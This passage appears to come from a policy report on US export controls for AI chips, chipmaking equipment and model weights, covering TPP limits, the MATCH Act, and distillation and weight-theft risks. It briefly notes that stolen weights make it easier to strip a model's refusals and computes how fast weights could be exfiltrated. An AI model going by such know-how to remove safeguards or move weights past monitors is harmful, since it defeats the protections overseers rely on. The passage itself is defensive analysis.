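Nvidia therefore used silicon as large as the H100's and turned off much of its computing capacity. An H20 takes up as much of a plant's scarce output as an H100 but has 15 percent of its computing power. The density test thus succeeded in making computing power expensive for Chinese buyers, even in a chip that needed no licence. But the rule no longer limited the speed of the links between chips, so Nvidia restored it to 900 gigabytes per second, and the rule had never limited memory.

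### Training a model and running it

TPP is a fairly good guide to how useful a chip is for training, because training processes large batches of data at once, which keeps the chip's calculating units busy. A developer would need at least 6.7 H20s to match the peak speed of one H100.

Buyers can make up for a limit on each chip's performance by buying more chips if the extra cost is small. IFP estimates that a training cluster of B30As, a weaker version of Nvidia's B300 proposed for China, would cost about 20 percent more than a B300 cluster of equal computing power. The H20 is much slower for its size, so the extra cost of training on it would be far higher.

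TPP is a worse guide to how well a chip runs a finished model. A chatbot first processes the user's whole prompt, a stage called prefill, and then writes its answer one token, or piece of a word, at a time. *RPU* (2026), a paper proposing a new processor for this work, explains that computing speed limits prefill. The second stage, decoding, needs little computing and a lot of memory, according to *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026). The chip has to read the model's weights from memory again for each token it writes.

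Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of 8 bits each, or 70 gigabytes. A chip serving one user must read all the weights to generate each token. The H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so each token takes about 21 milliseconds and the chip can generate at most 48 tokens per second. The H20 can read 4 trillion bytes per second and generate at most 57 tokens. Processing the prompt, called prefill, takes about 140 billion operations per token, which limits the H100 to roughly 14,100 tokens per second and the H20 to 2,100. The H20 is therefore much slower at processing a prompt but about 19 percent faster at generating the reply.

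The H20's advantage disappears on a busy server. The chip can read the weights once to produce a token for each of many users, so adding users increases the amount of arithmetic but not the amount of data read from the weights. On the same simplified figures, the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 44 simultaneous users. This calculation ignores the memory that each conversation takes up, which would favor the H20 because it has 96 gigabytes to the H100's 80.

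Ning and Wentzlaff (2025), in *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, tested the rules by modelling many possible chips. Their best compliant designs were 4 percent faster than a restricted chip at prefill and 27 percent faster at decoding. Chips with the same theoretical speed varied widely in performance. Adding architectural features to the measure made that spread up to 42.4 times narrower.

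The mismatch between calculation speed and memory is likely to grow. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled about every 1.4 years, while memory size and bandwidth took about 3.3 years or slightly longer to double. As calculation outpaces memory, more of a chip's speed goes unused in decoding.

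### Servers, memory and foundries

From the start, the 2022 rule also covered servers and circuit boards containing a controlled chip, under a separate code, 4A090. Otherwise an exporter could have avoided the control by mounting the chip on a card. One commenter objected that a single chip could bring a whole civilian product under control, as a single part did under the arms rules for satellites. BIS replied that the chip changes what the computer can do. It limited 4A090 to general-purpose computers, leaving out routers and DNA sequencers.

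Classification was harder because many servers already had other codes, often for their encryption functions. The 2022 rule extended its controls to any item on the control list that matched the chip limits. After exporters complained that their systems could not handle this, BIS added a separate entry, ending in ".z", to nine existing codes in 2023. It also required exporters to put the codes of controlled chips and equipment on their invoices so foreign buyers would know what they had received.

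In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced a control on high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips. This memory consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor, and it provides the fast reading that decoding needs. In *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), BIS says that advanced AI models need its capacity and bandwidth. Exporters had to comply with the new control by 31 December.

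The control covers memory stacks that transfer more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of area. Each of the H100's five stacks has an area of roughly 120 square millimetres and transfers about 670 gigabytes per second, which is more than 5 per square millimetre. The two largest makers, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean, so the control relied on the direct product rule. It mainly hurt Chinese designers such as Huawei, who needed separate stacks to pair with their own processors. It did not cover memory already packaged with a processor, and the H20, which has 96 gigabytes of such memory, could still go to China.

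The chip definition also depended on honest designers. A foundry, or contract chipmaker, may not have the contractual right to examine a design closely or be able to work out a chip's speed from the design files. In 2023 BIS told foundries to be suspicious of products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but it later found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the limits. A customer could also order smaller pieces and have another company combine them in one package.

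In October 2024 TechInsights found silicon made by TSMC in a Huawei AI processor. TSMC had reportedly made it for Sophgo, a Chinese designer that denied any business with Huawei.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), issued that January, reversed the burden of proof. If a foundry or packaging company wants to export a processor made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process or a more advanced one, the rule presumes that it is an upper-tier data-centre chip. The company can overcome the presumption in three ways:

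- The designer is on a list of approved companies, such as Nvidia, Apple and MediaTek, or has temporary "authorized" status. The second option is for designers from Taiwan and a group of mostly allied countries, without a parent in China or another D:5 country, whose foundries report on them to BIS every quarter.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
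- One of 24 approved packaging companies confirms the same thing.

For products without high-bandwidth memory, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. Transistor count is a weaker measure of AI performance than TPP, but a foundry can check it. The limit also allows for ordinary commercial chips. In 2025 the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi announced a processor, reportedly made by TSMC, with 19 billion transistors, well below the limit.

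Designers with authorized status originally had until April 2026 to apply for approval. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to 31 December 2026.

### Fixed limits and moving ones

The US government kept raising the MTOPS limits in the 1990s because ordinary computers kept exceeding them, but BIS has deliberately left the 4,800 limit unchanged. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead of China was no longer enough and that the United States should seek as large a lead as possible. A fixed limit widens the lead without new rules if China cannot make comparable chips. At the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, after five years the leading chip is about 11 times as fast as a chip at the limit. They put the actual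 gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips at 23.6 times before a change of policy on H200 sales and 3.54 times after it.

A fixed performance limit covers more ordinary products each year. The consumer exemption delays this, but the RTX 4090, a consumer card, had passed the 4,800 limit before BIS wrote the exemption. Designers can also use a published limit to work out exactly how much performance they can sell, as Nvidia did with the A800 and H20.

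In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if a company redesigned a chip around the limit to make it useful for AI, she would control it the next day. That approach closes gaps quickly, but chips take years to develop and manufacturers have to order production months ahead. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, although it was below every published limit. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for stock and orders it could no longer use.

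Ning and Wentzlaff instead propose limits on several architectural features, so that a gaming chip could be fast at graphics but inherently poor at AI. Such limits would match the purpose of the controls better than TPP does and remove the need to consider how a company markets its product, but they would also give exporters more to calculate. Commenters on the 2022 rule already thought only a small group of specialists could fully understand it, and warned that other companies would either break it unknowingly or refuse legal sales to be safe.

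## Chipmaking equipment, its parts and the allied suppliers, 2019–2026

A limit on chip sales is less effective if the buyer can make the same chips at home. BIS's October 2022 rule therefore also restricted chipmaking machines. Many of the best machines are Dutch or Japanese, so BIS had to either persuade those governments to adopt similar limits or claim authority over their companies' goods.

### A few makers of very large machines

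Five companies supply most of the world's equipment for making advanced chips: ASML of the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron of Japan, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States. ASML makes lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon wafers with light. Only ASML sells machines that use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light. Its main rivals in older types are Nikon and Canon of Japan. The other four of the five companies mostly make machines that coat, etch, clean or inspect the wafers.

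These machines easily meet the controllability test that Goodman and colleagues proposed for supercomputers in 1995. An EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes, costs well over $150 million and needs the maker's engineers to install it.

Chipmakers also depend on equipment suppliers after the sale. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron station full-time staff in their customers' factories to replace parts and recalibrate machines. An older ASML machine regularly needs a new laser, usually from the ASML subsidiary Cymer or Gigaphoton of Japan. A control on parts and servicing can therefore affect machines that reached China years ago.

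### From EUV to older machines

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to ship an EUV machine to China. American officials lobbied against the sale, and the Dutch let the licence lapse in mid-2019. Washington had few other options because an American audit reportedly found that US parts made up less than 25 percent of the machine's value, too little for US export controls to apply under the de minimis rule. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China.

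The narrowest line that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is roughly

$$\text{line width} = k_1\,\frac{\lambda}{\text{NA}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the light, NA describes how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and $k_1$ reflects how well the factory runs its process and is typically 0.3 in advanced factories. The best older machines use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an NA of 1.35, so they can print lines about 43 nanometres wide. They are called immersion machines because a film of water sits between the lens and the wafer. A standard EUV machine, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and an NA of 0.33, can print lines about 12 nanometres wide.

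A factory without EUV can get round this limit with multi-patterning. In one version, it prints a line, coats both sides with a thin film and then etches the original line away, which leaves two lines in place of one. Doing this twice brings the 43 nanometres down to about 11. SMIC used DUV machines to make Huawei's 7-nanometre phone processor. Each extra round adds cost and another chance to misalign the layers, so more chips fail. Multi-patterning also requires good deposition and etching machines, which is one reason the controls spread to them.

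The October 2022 rule covered certain deposition machines by type. It also required sellers to get a licence to send any item subject to the EAR, even a replacement valve, to factories in China that made advanced chips. American citizens, permanent residents and companies also needed a licence to help such a factory, even if they handled no American goods. Toolmakers pulled American staff out of Chinese factories within days. A year later BIS exempted individual Americans working for companies based in allied countries.

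At first these limits mainly reduced the sales of American companies, which wanted their foreign rivals to face the same limits. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, replied in December 2022 that the Netherlands had already given up EUV sales to China. He said China provided about 15 percent of ASML's sales but 25 percent or more of its American competitors' sales.

In January 2023 the three governments reached an understanding that they did not publish. Unlike the members of CoCom, they had no common list, and each wrote its own rules:

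| In force | Government | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Japan | 23 types of equipment for deposition, etching, cleaning, lithography and inspection |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | ASML's more precise immersion machines and some deposition machines |
| November 2023 | United States | Two less precise ASML immersion machines, if meant for advanced factories |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Dutch licences for those two machines |
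| December 2024 | United States | More equipment and software, and more foreign-made machines |
| April 2025 | Netherlands | Some measuring and inspection equipment |

The Dutch and American rules distinguished ASML's machines by how accurately they align one layer with the next. The Dutch rule of 2023 covered machines with errors of up to 1.5 nanometres, while the American rule extended to 2.4. BIS set the de minimis threshold for the less precise machines at zero, so any controlled American content brought them under the American rule. The threshold did not apply if the exporting country controlled the same machines itself. The Netherlands adopted much the same restriction in September 2024, which allowed ASML to apply for licences in The Hague instead of Washington.

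Japan's rule required individual licences for exports to China but not to 42 friendlier countries and regions, although it did not mention China by name. Tighter controls would have been riskier for Japan. In spring 2024 Tokyo Electron earned about half its revenue in China, and Chinese officials reportedly warned that Japan could lose its supply of critical minerals if it imposed new limits on sales and servicing.

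### The December 2024 rules

On 2 December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its controls to more foreign-made equipment. It explained that China was paying for research, new factories and domestic toolmakers to work around the earlier restrictions. The law firm Covington describes two new foreign direct product rules, one based on where the machine is going and the other on who is buying it.

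| | Destination rule | Footnote 5 rule |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | The seller knows the machine is going to Macau or a D:5 country | The seller knows that a company marked with footnote 5 on the Entity List is involved, or will get the machine as part of its equipment |
| Machines covered | The most advanced types, for example for lithography, etching and deposition | Most other chipmaking equipment, including types used for older chips |
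| De minimis threshold if the machine contains a controlled US-origin chip | Zero | Zero |

Like the Russia rule, both rules cover goods made directly with listed US technology or in a plant equipped with it. They also cover a machine that merely contains a part from such a plant, such as an etching machine with one Taiwanese control chip. Covington calls this test a new approach. So many chip factories are equipped with the listed technology that BIS told sellers to treat a single chip inside a machine as a warning sign that the footnote 5 rule may apply.

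Footnote 5 first covered 16 companies, including several SMIC affiliates and the chipmakers SwaySure, PXW and Fujian Jinhua. BIS added 140 names to the Entity List the same day. Exporters had asked BIS to identify the Chinese factories that made advanced chips, because otherwise each seller had to find out for itself. Publishing a company's name spares sellers that work, but only while the company buys under that name.

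The destination rule exempts sellers in more than 30 listed countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, from needing an American licence. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel are not on the list. Sellers in any unlisted country that adopts equivalent controls are also exempt. Companies with a parent in China or another D:5 country cannot use the exemption.

The footnote 5 exemptions also depend on the seller's nationality. A Malaysian company that ships a basic etching machine from Malaysia to a footnote 5 factory in China needs an American licence, while a Japanese company shipping the same machine from the same port generally does not. The exemption is narrower for one group of machines that can help to make both advanced and older chips. Shipments of those machines from Malaysia need a licence even if the seller is Japanese, and shipments from South Korea need one unless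 South Korea has equivalent controls.

BIS also added controls on some software and technology that make old equipment more useful. The new codes cover software for designing multi-patterned chips and for raising the output of controlled DUV machines, as well as technology that lets certain lithography machines process over 1 percent more wafers an hour. A software key, the code that unlocks a program or machine, now has the same classification as whatever it unlocks, so renewing a customer's subscription can require a licence. To slow China's own toolmakers, BIS widened an existing licence requirement for items on the control list that go into Chinese-made chip equipment. It now applies even if that equipment only packages finished chips.

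As with Russia in 2022, the exemptions let the United States avoid a dispute with its closest partners. They also left Dutch and Japanese sales subject to those countries' own laws. According to ChinaTalk, both countries still let their companies service machines in Chinese factories even if the companies can no longer sell those machines there, while American toolmakers cannot do the same work.

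### Korean-owned factories in China

Samsung makes memory chips in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes them in Wuxi and Dalian. The October 2022 rule would have required a licence for much of the equipment and many of the parts these factories use, so BIS gave both companies a one-year reprieve. In October 2023 it made them validated end users, which let suppliers ship approved items to those sites without individual licences.

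BIS withdrew that status in August 2025, with effect from 31 December. It said it would license what the factories needed to keep running but would not let them expand or upgrade. It expected about 1,000 more licence applications a year. South Korea objected, and shortly before the deadline BIS reportedly approved each company's equipment shipments for all of 2026. The factories stayed open, but their owners now depend on annual approval from Washington, which makes investments there that take several years to pay off risky.

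### What China bought and what it built

Chinese factories bought chipmaking equipment heavily while they could, and most of these purchases were legal. According to the industry association SEMI, China spent $28.3 billion on the equipment in 2022, $36.6 billion in 2023 and $49.6 billion in 2024, or 42 percent of world sales that year. The House Select Committee on China calculated in 2025 that Chinese customers had spent $38 billion with the five leading toolmakers in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022.

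The timing of China's purchases suggests stockpiling, but that may not explain all of them. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 percent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 percent in the third, when the Dutch rule took effect. It was 49 percent in the first half of 2024, even though sales of the more precise machines had largely stopped. ASML said it was also filling old Chinese orders that it had delayed while other customers had priority. China was also adding much capacity for ordinary chips, which the controls did not aim to prevent.

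Quell (2026), in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, reports that ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its sales in 2026. China's share was 36 percent in 2024, but its purchases would fall much less in euros because demand for AI chips has greatly increased ASML's total sales. Those reached a record €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace, 20 percent would be about €9.4 billion a year, not far below the €10.2 billion ASML earned in China in 2024.

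Buyers also found ways around the lists. SMIC built a bridge to carry wafers between a listed factory in Shanghai and an unlisted one next door, according to SemiAnalysis. SwaySure, which reportedly has ties to Huawei, could buy foreign equipment until BIS listed it in December 2024. Sellers sometimes broke the rules. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million for using its South Korean subsidiary to send machines to SMIC without licences.

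The equipment has not let SMIC catch up with TSMC. In December 2025 TechInsights found that a new Huawei phone processor used an improved SMIC process, but one still clearly behind the 5-nanometre process TSMC introduced in 2020. Huawei's output of AI chips is harder to judge. A senior Commerce official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 that year. Some private estimates were about four times as high, partly because Huawei had a stock of TSMC-made silicon.

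Chinese toolmakers grew quickly under the controls. Revenue at Naura, the largest, rose from 9.7 billion yuan in 2021 to 29.8 billion in 2024. By late 2025 the government reportedly required chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. Wennink had warned in January 2023 that China would learn to make whatever it could not buy. But China had been subsidising toolmakers for years before the controls, so some of this growth would have happened anyway.

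ChinaTalk judges that Chinese deposition and etching tools are at or near the level needed for advanced chips, although China would struggle to build enough of them. China is much further behind in lithography. A Chinese team that included former ASML engineers had reportedly built a prototype EUV machine by early 2025, but it had not made a working chip by the end of that year.

The controls have therefore probably delayed China most in lithography, where one foreign company dominates and no Chinese product comes close. They have delayed it much less where China could buy older machines, maintain them and compensate with more processing steps.

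### Congress and the MATCH Act

A bill before Congress, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, would force the allies to close these gaps. Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced it on 2 April 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*, which lists 19 Republican and 9 Democratic co-sponsors. A similar bill is in the Senate.

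The act would write the existing equipment controls into law, so no president could drop them without Congress. They would cover any advanced Chinese factory, as well as SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. A June version filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) gives the administration 90 days to identify the most important equipment and factories, and requires annual updates for five years. Allies would have 150 days to match the American rules, including the ban on servicing. If they did not, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies through the foreign direct product rule.

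The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) argues that weaker Dutch and Japanese rules let China import hundreds of older DUV machines and use them for advanced chips. It expects a ban on servicing to make the machines Huawei relies on obsolete within a few years. Some of the experts ChinaTalk cites think such equipment would stop working within a year without servicing.

The shorter estimate looks doubtful. ASML and Tokyo Electron mostly hire Chinese engineers to service their machines in China, and those engineers could stay and do the same work for a new employer. Parts would be harder to replace, though Beijing RSLaser might supply lasers and unauthorised vendors already copy other components. It is also unclear whether the bill would stop Cymer and Gigaphoton from delivering lasers for an ASML machine. If it did not, the servicing ban would be much less effective.

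The Dutch government objects to the principle as well as the cost. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do any business in China. According to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026), prime minister Rob Jetten called the bill extremely unwise, and unnecessary given existing agreements. The Netherlands had joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on chip and AI supply chains, in June, but this had not won it an exemption.

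Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reports that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands at a meeting of trade ministers on 30 November. Germany has its own companies to protect, since Zeiss and Trumpf are major suppliers to ASML. The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that European controls worked and that there was "no leakage". His statement does not answer FDD Action's complaint, which is mainly about sales and repairs that European law allows.

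IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that the MATCH Act puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, which would be most of its Chinese business. In early December, JP Morgan cut its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent because of the bill.

ChinaTalk compares the dispute with the one over the Siberian pipeline but expects less damage. In 1982, the Europeans wanted Soviet gas for their energy security, whereas this bill threatens the income of particular companies, and the United States has been negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese for years. ASML would also find it harder to defy Washington than the pipeline's suppliers did, because it needs American components for every machine it sells, including those for TSMC and Samsung. This dependence makes the threat credible, but it also gives European companies a reason to look for other suppliers,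 as the satellite makers did.

Supporters of the Match Act want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which the House passed in July by 216 votes to 212. According to *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (Darroch, 2026), a final vote was due later in December 2026, while Republicans still controlled both chambers. Sjoerdsma cut short a visit to Qatar to lobby in Washington that week. He had already told parliament that the cabinet was preparing for the Match Act to pass.

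## The AI Diffusion Rule and the control on model weights, 2025–2026

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Earlier chip controls had mainly restricted sales to China and other countries of concern. The new rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, and it created the first American export control on model weights. Companies had until 15 May to comply.

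The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), gives two reasons for applying worldwide. Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries with no restrictions, and anyone with a large enough cluster of chips could train a leading model in any country.

### Three groups of countries

The rule sorted countries by how likely BIS thought they were to let chips or weights reach China:

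| Group | Chips | Weights of the most advanced closed models |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and 18 allies, such as Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | No licence for local and allied companies that made certain promises | No licence for the same companies |
| Most other countries, such as Poland, Switzerland, India and the United Arab Emirates | Licences normally granted up to a national cap, then refused | Licences normally refused, except that companies from the top group could store weights there securely |
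| Macau and the D:5 countries, such as China and Russia | Licences normally refused | Licences normally refused |

BIS set the caps in TPP. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the limits convert as follows:

| Limit for the middle group | TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| National cap for 2025–2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
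| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| One approved company in one country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

A government that promised to protect the chips could have its national cap doubled. Large cloud companies from top-group countries could get a single approval to build data centres in most of the world. In return, they had to keep at least three quarters of their computing power in top-group countries and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group. American cloud companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

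The 18 allies included only 10 of the European Union's 27 members. Goods move freely inside the EU, but a German company would have needed an American licence to send a large number of chips to a Polish one. Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said on the day of the announcement that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. Poland and Switzerland also objected. BIS said it had chosen countries that guarded against diversion and whose companies would use AI to advance shared interests, but those criteria do not make clear why Ireland qualified and Poland did not.

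Nvidia and Oracle criticized the rule, and WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused* cites predictions that it would make American companies less competitive. Critics expected countries in the middle group to turn to Chinese chips. This argument was weak in the short run, because Huawei could not make enough AI chips even for China, but stronger over ten years, because a government planning a national data centre has reason to avoid a supplier whose government can cap sales. The AI developer Anthropic supported the rule and wanted a lower limit on small orders.

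### What size of model crossed the line

The new code, ECCN 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A closed model is one whose developer has not published the weights. BIS did not control smaller models because companies already stored those models' weights all over the world and foreign developers could make their own.

Developers train language models on text cut into tokens. For each token, the computer uses every weight in one multiplication and one addition to produce a prediction. It then needs about twice as many operations to work out how to adjust the weights. That makes six operations per weight per token, so for a model with $N$ weights and $D$ training tokens,

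$$\text{training operations} \approx 6ND$$

A model with a trillion weights therefore reaches the limit at about 16.7 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times 10^{12} \times (1.67 \times 10^{13}) \approx 10^{26}$$

The two best-known open models of the time were well below it:

| Model | Weights used per token | Training tokens | Operations | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1, July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 38% |
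| DeepSeek's V3, December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 3% |

DeepSeek's model has 671 billion weights but uses only a small part of them for each token, which makes training much cheaper.

An H100 working at 40 percent of its peak speed would need about 2.9 million days to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A developer could finish in three months with 32,500 of them. Renting the chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $140 million.

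These figures also show a weakness in the national cap, which would not have kept a middle-group country below the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations that BIS set for weights. A developer with all 49,900 H100s allowed to such a country could reach that threshold in about two months. The caps were meant to slow these countries down. BIS wanted the limits for approved companies to keep those companies about a year behind the largest clusters, and it expected leading developers to need far more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations within a few years.

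### Where the weights could go

The direct product rule extended the control to weights trained abroad. Suppose a French company trained a model with 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in France on Nvidia chips. It could have given a copy to a German company without a licence, or kept one in its own secure data centre in Kenya. It would have needed a US licence to give a copy to a Kenyan bank, and the US government would normally have refused. The control would still have applied if the company had trained the model further on chips with no American technology.

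The Kenyan bank could still have used the model over the internet, because the rule did not restrict access through a chatbot or a programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send questions to a model. This followed BIS's usual treatment of software. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS treats letting a foreigner download a program as an export, but has not treated letting the foreigner use it on an American server as one if no code is transferred.

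The rule also exempted published weights. BIS judged that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks for the time being, because they were less powerful than the best closed models and helped small companies and safety researchers. If the French company had posted its weights online for anyone to download, it would not have needed a licence.

Open models could raise the limit. The code did not cover a closed model trained with fewer operations than the most efficient published methods would need to match the best open model. If matching it would take 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, weights trained with 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> would not be controlled. BIS reasoned that nobody would steal a model weaker than one they could download. A Chinese developer could therefore have loosened the American control by publishing a good enough model.

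The exemption's legal wording was narrower than that reasoning because it compared training operations, not ability. If a developer had used 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model worse than DeepSeek's V3, which took 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, the weights would still have needed a licence, even though nobody would have wanted to steal them.

### Tuned, compressed and distilled copies

Just as the steel tariffs needed a definition of a product made from steel, the control on model weights needed a definition of a model made from another model. Counting computational operations works well for some kinds of derived model and badly for others.

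Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little more, for instance on medical records. BIS counted all of a model's training, including the original training, so a tuned copy of a controlled model was also controlled. A tuned copy of an open model remained uncontrolled unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or a quarter of the figure for matching the best open model if that was higher. (BIS's explanation of the rule gives 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which seems to be a mistake.) A hospital that tuned Llama 3.1 on a billion tokens would use about 2.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, a ten-thousandth of the limit. It would need about 10 trillion tokens to exceed the limit, two thirds of what Meta used to train the original model.

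Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. A file with 4 bits per weight is a quarter of the size of one with 16, and the model often works nearly as well. The compressed copy is the product of the same training, so a control based on the number of training operations covers it, whereas one based on file size might not. A note to the direct product rule expressly mentions quantised copies. But an inspector who finds a file of weights cannot tell from it how many operations the training took, and would have to rely on the developer's records or recognise the model.

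Distillation is much harder to catch. A developer collects a strong model's answers and trains a second model, the student, to imitate them. The student need not contain any of the first model's weights, and it can be small and take little compute to train. Training a student with 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens takes 4.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, about a two-thousandth of the limit.

BIS wrote a test for this problem. If more than 10 percent of a student model's training operations used unpublished answers from a single teacher model, the developer had to add the operations spent on generating those answers. If the teacher's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train the teacher. A small student of a teacher trained with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations would then exceed the control threshold.

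The distillation campaigns that American laboratories later reported suggest that 10 percent was far too high. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting answers from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges across the three campaigns.

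If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion, or 0.2 percent of the tokens DeepSeek used to train V3. Even a developer that obtained all the answers and trained on them ten times would reach only about 2 percent. Reaching 10 percent in one pass would have taken some 740 million exchanges. But developers use such answers late in training, to teach a model that has already been trained on most of the internet how to reason or write code, when a small number of good examples can help a great deal.

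A lower percentage would not have solved the problem. Only the student's developer knows where the student's training data came from, and a developer that uses fraudulent accounts is unlikely to tell BIS. The test also excluded answers that were already published. And all three Chinese companies publish the weights of major models, so the control would not have covered those models, regardless of which teacher models they were trained on.

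Requiring an export licence for a model's answers would control distillation directly, but it would also cover every foreigner who asks a chatbot a question. In practice, laboratories have to defend against distillation themselves. They can check who their customers are and look for accounts that ask thousands of similar questions. Anthropic's report shows that a laboratory can detect distillation campaigns, but also that these campaigns can collect millions of answers before anybody stops them.

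### Whether to control a file

The main argument for controlling weights is that whoever has them benefits from the chips used to train them. If the United States stops a Chinese company from buying 32,500 H100s, but the company obtains the weights of a model trained on that many, it has the model without the training run that the chip controls were meant to prevent. Running the model also takes far fewer chips than training it. Weights that take up a terabyte fit in the memory of 13 H100s, although serving millions of users would take many more.

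Theft is also hard to undo. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers. Within about two weeks anyone could download them from a file-sharing network, and Meta could not get them back. BIS also worried that having the weights makes it easier to remove a model's refusals to help with weapons. These dangers justify strong protection for weights, but it is less clear that they justify a licensing system, because a licence requirement would do little to stop theft.

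A lawful exporter who ignored the rule would have been hard to catch as well. A trillion weights stored at one byte each fill a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A 10-gigabit link, which is nothing unusual in a data centre, carries that in

$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bits}}{10^{10}\ \text{bits per second}} = 800\ \text{seconds}$$

or a little over 13 minutes. The file can be encrypted, and it also fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. No customs officer sees it leave. A company with a reputation and government contracts to lose would probably have complied anyway, as most suppliers did with the Huawei rules.

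A more serious objection was that the control could protect only the lead that the best closed model had over the best open one, and the difference in training operations is a poor measure of that lead. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that pace, a model trained two years after the rule could match an earlier 10<sup>26</sup>-operation model with an eighth of the operations, and the rule would not restrict its export. BIS called operation counts a reasonable proxy and said it would consider better measures as they became available.

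The exemption for published weights meant that a developer could lawfully release a model to everyone even if it could not lawfully sell the same model to a bank in Kenya. To close this gap, BIS would have had to make developers get permission before publishing, the kind of requirement challenged in the encryption cases of the 1990s. The exemption spared BIS a dispute over whether the First Amendment protects model weights, which are numbers produced by training rather than written by a person.

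### Protecting weights from theft

The rule addressed theft most directly through its security conditions, which applied to weights stored abroad under the exceptions. According to AGORA's archived copy of the regulation, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), companies had to keep the weights on machines that no other organisation used, vet the people who could enter the data centre alone and pass a yearly outside audit.

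They also had to limit how fast data could leave. Any connection through which somebody could extract the weights in six months or less had to pass through a narrow, closely checked API. For a one-terabyte file, that covers any connection faster than about 63 kilobytes per second, which is much slower than ordinary home broadband. The condition relies on the one physical property that weights still have, their size. Stealing a large model means moving a terabyte past the monitors, which takes far longer than the second an employee would need to steal a password list.

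Because export rules apply only to exports, a developer that kept its weights in the United States and sought no special status abroad did not have to meet the conditions. This was a large gap, since most of the leading models were in the United States.

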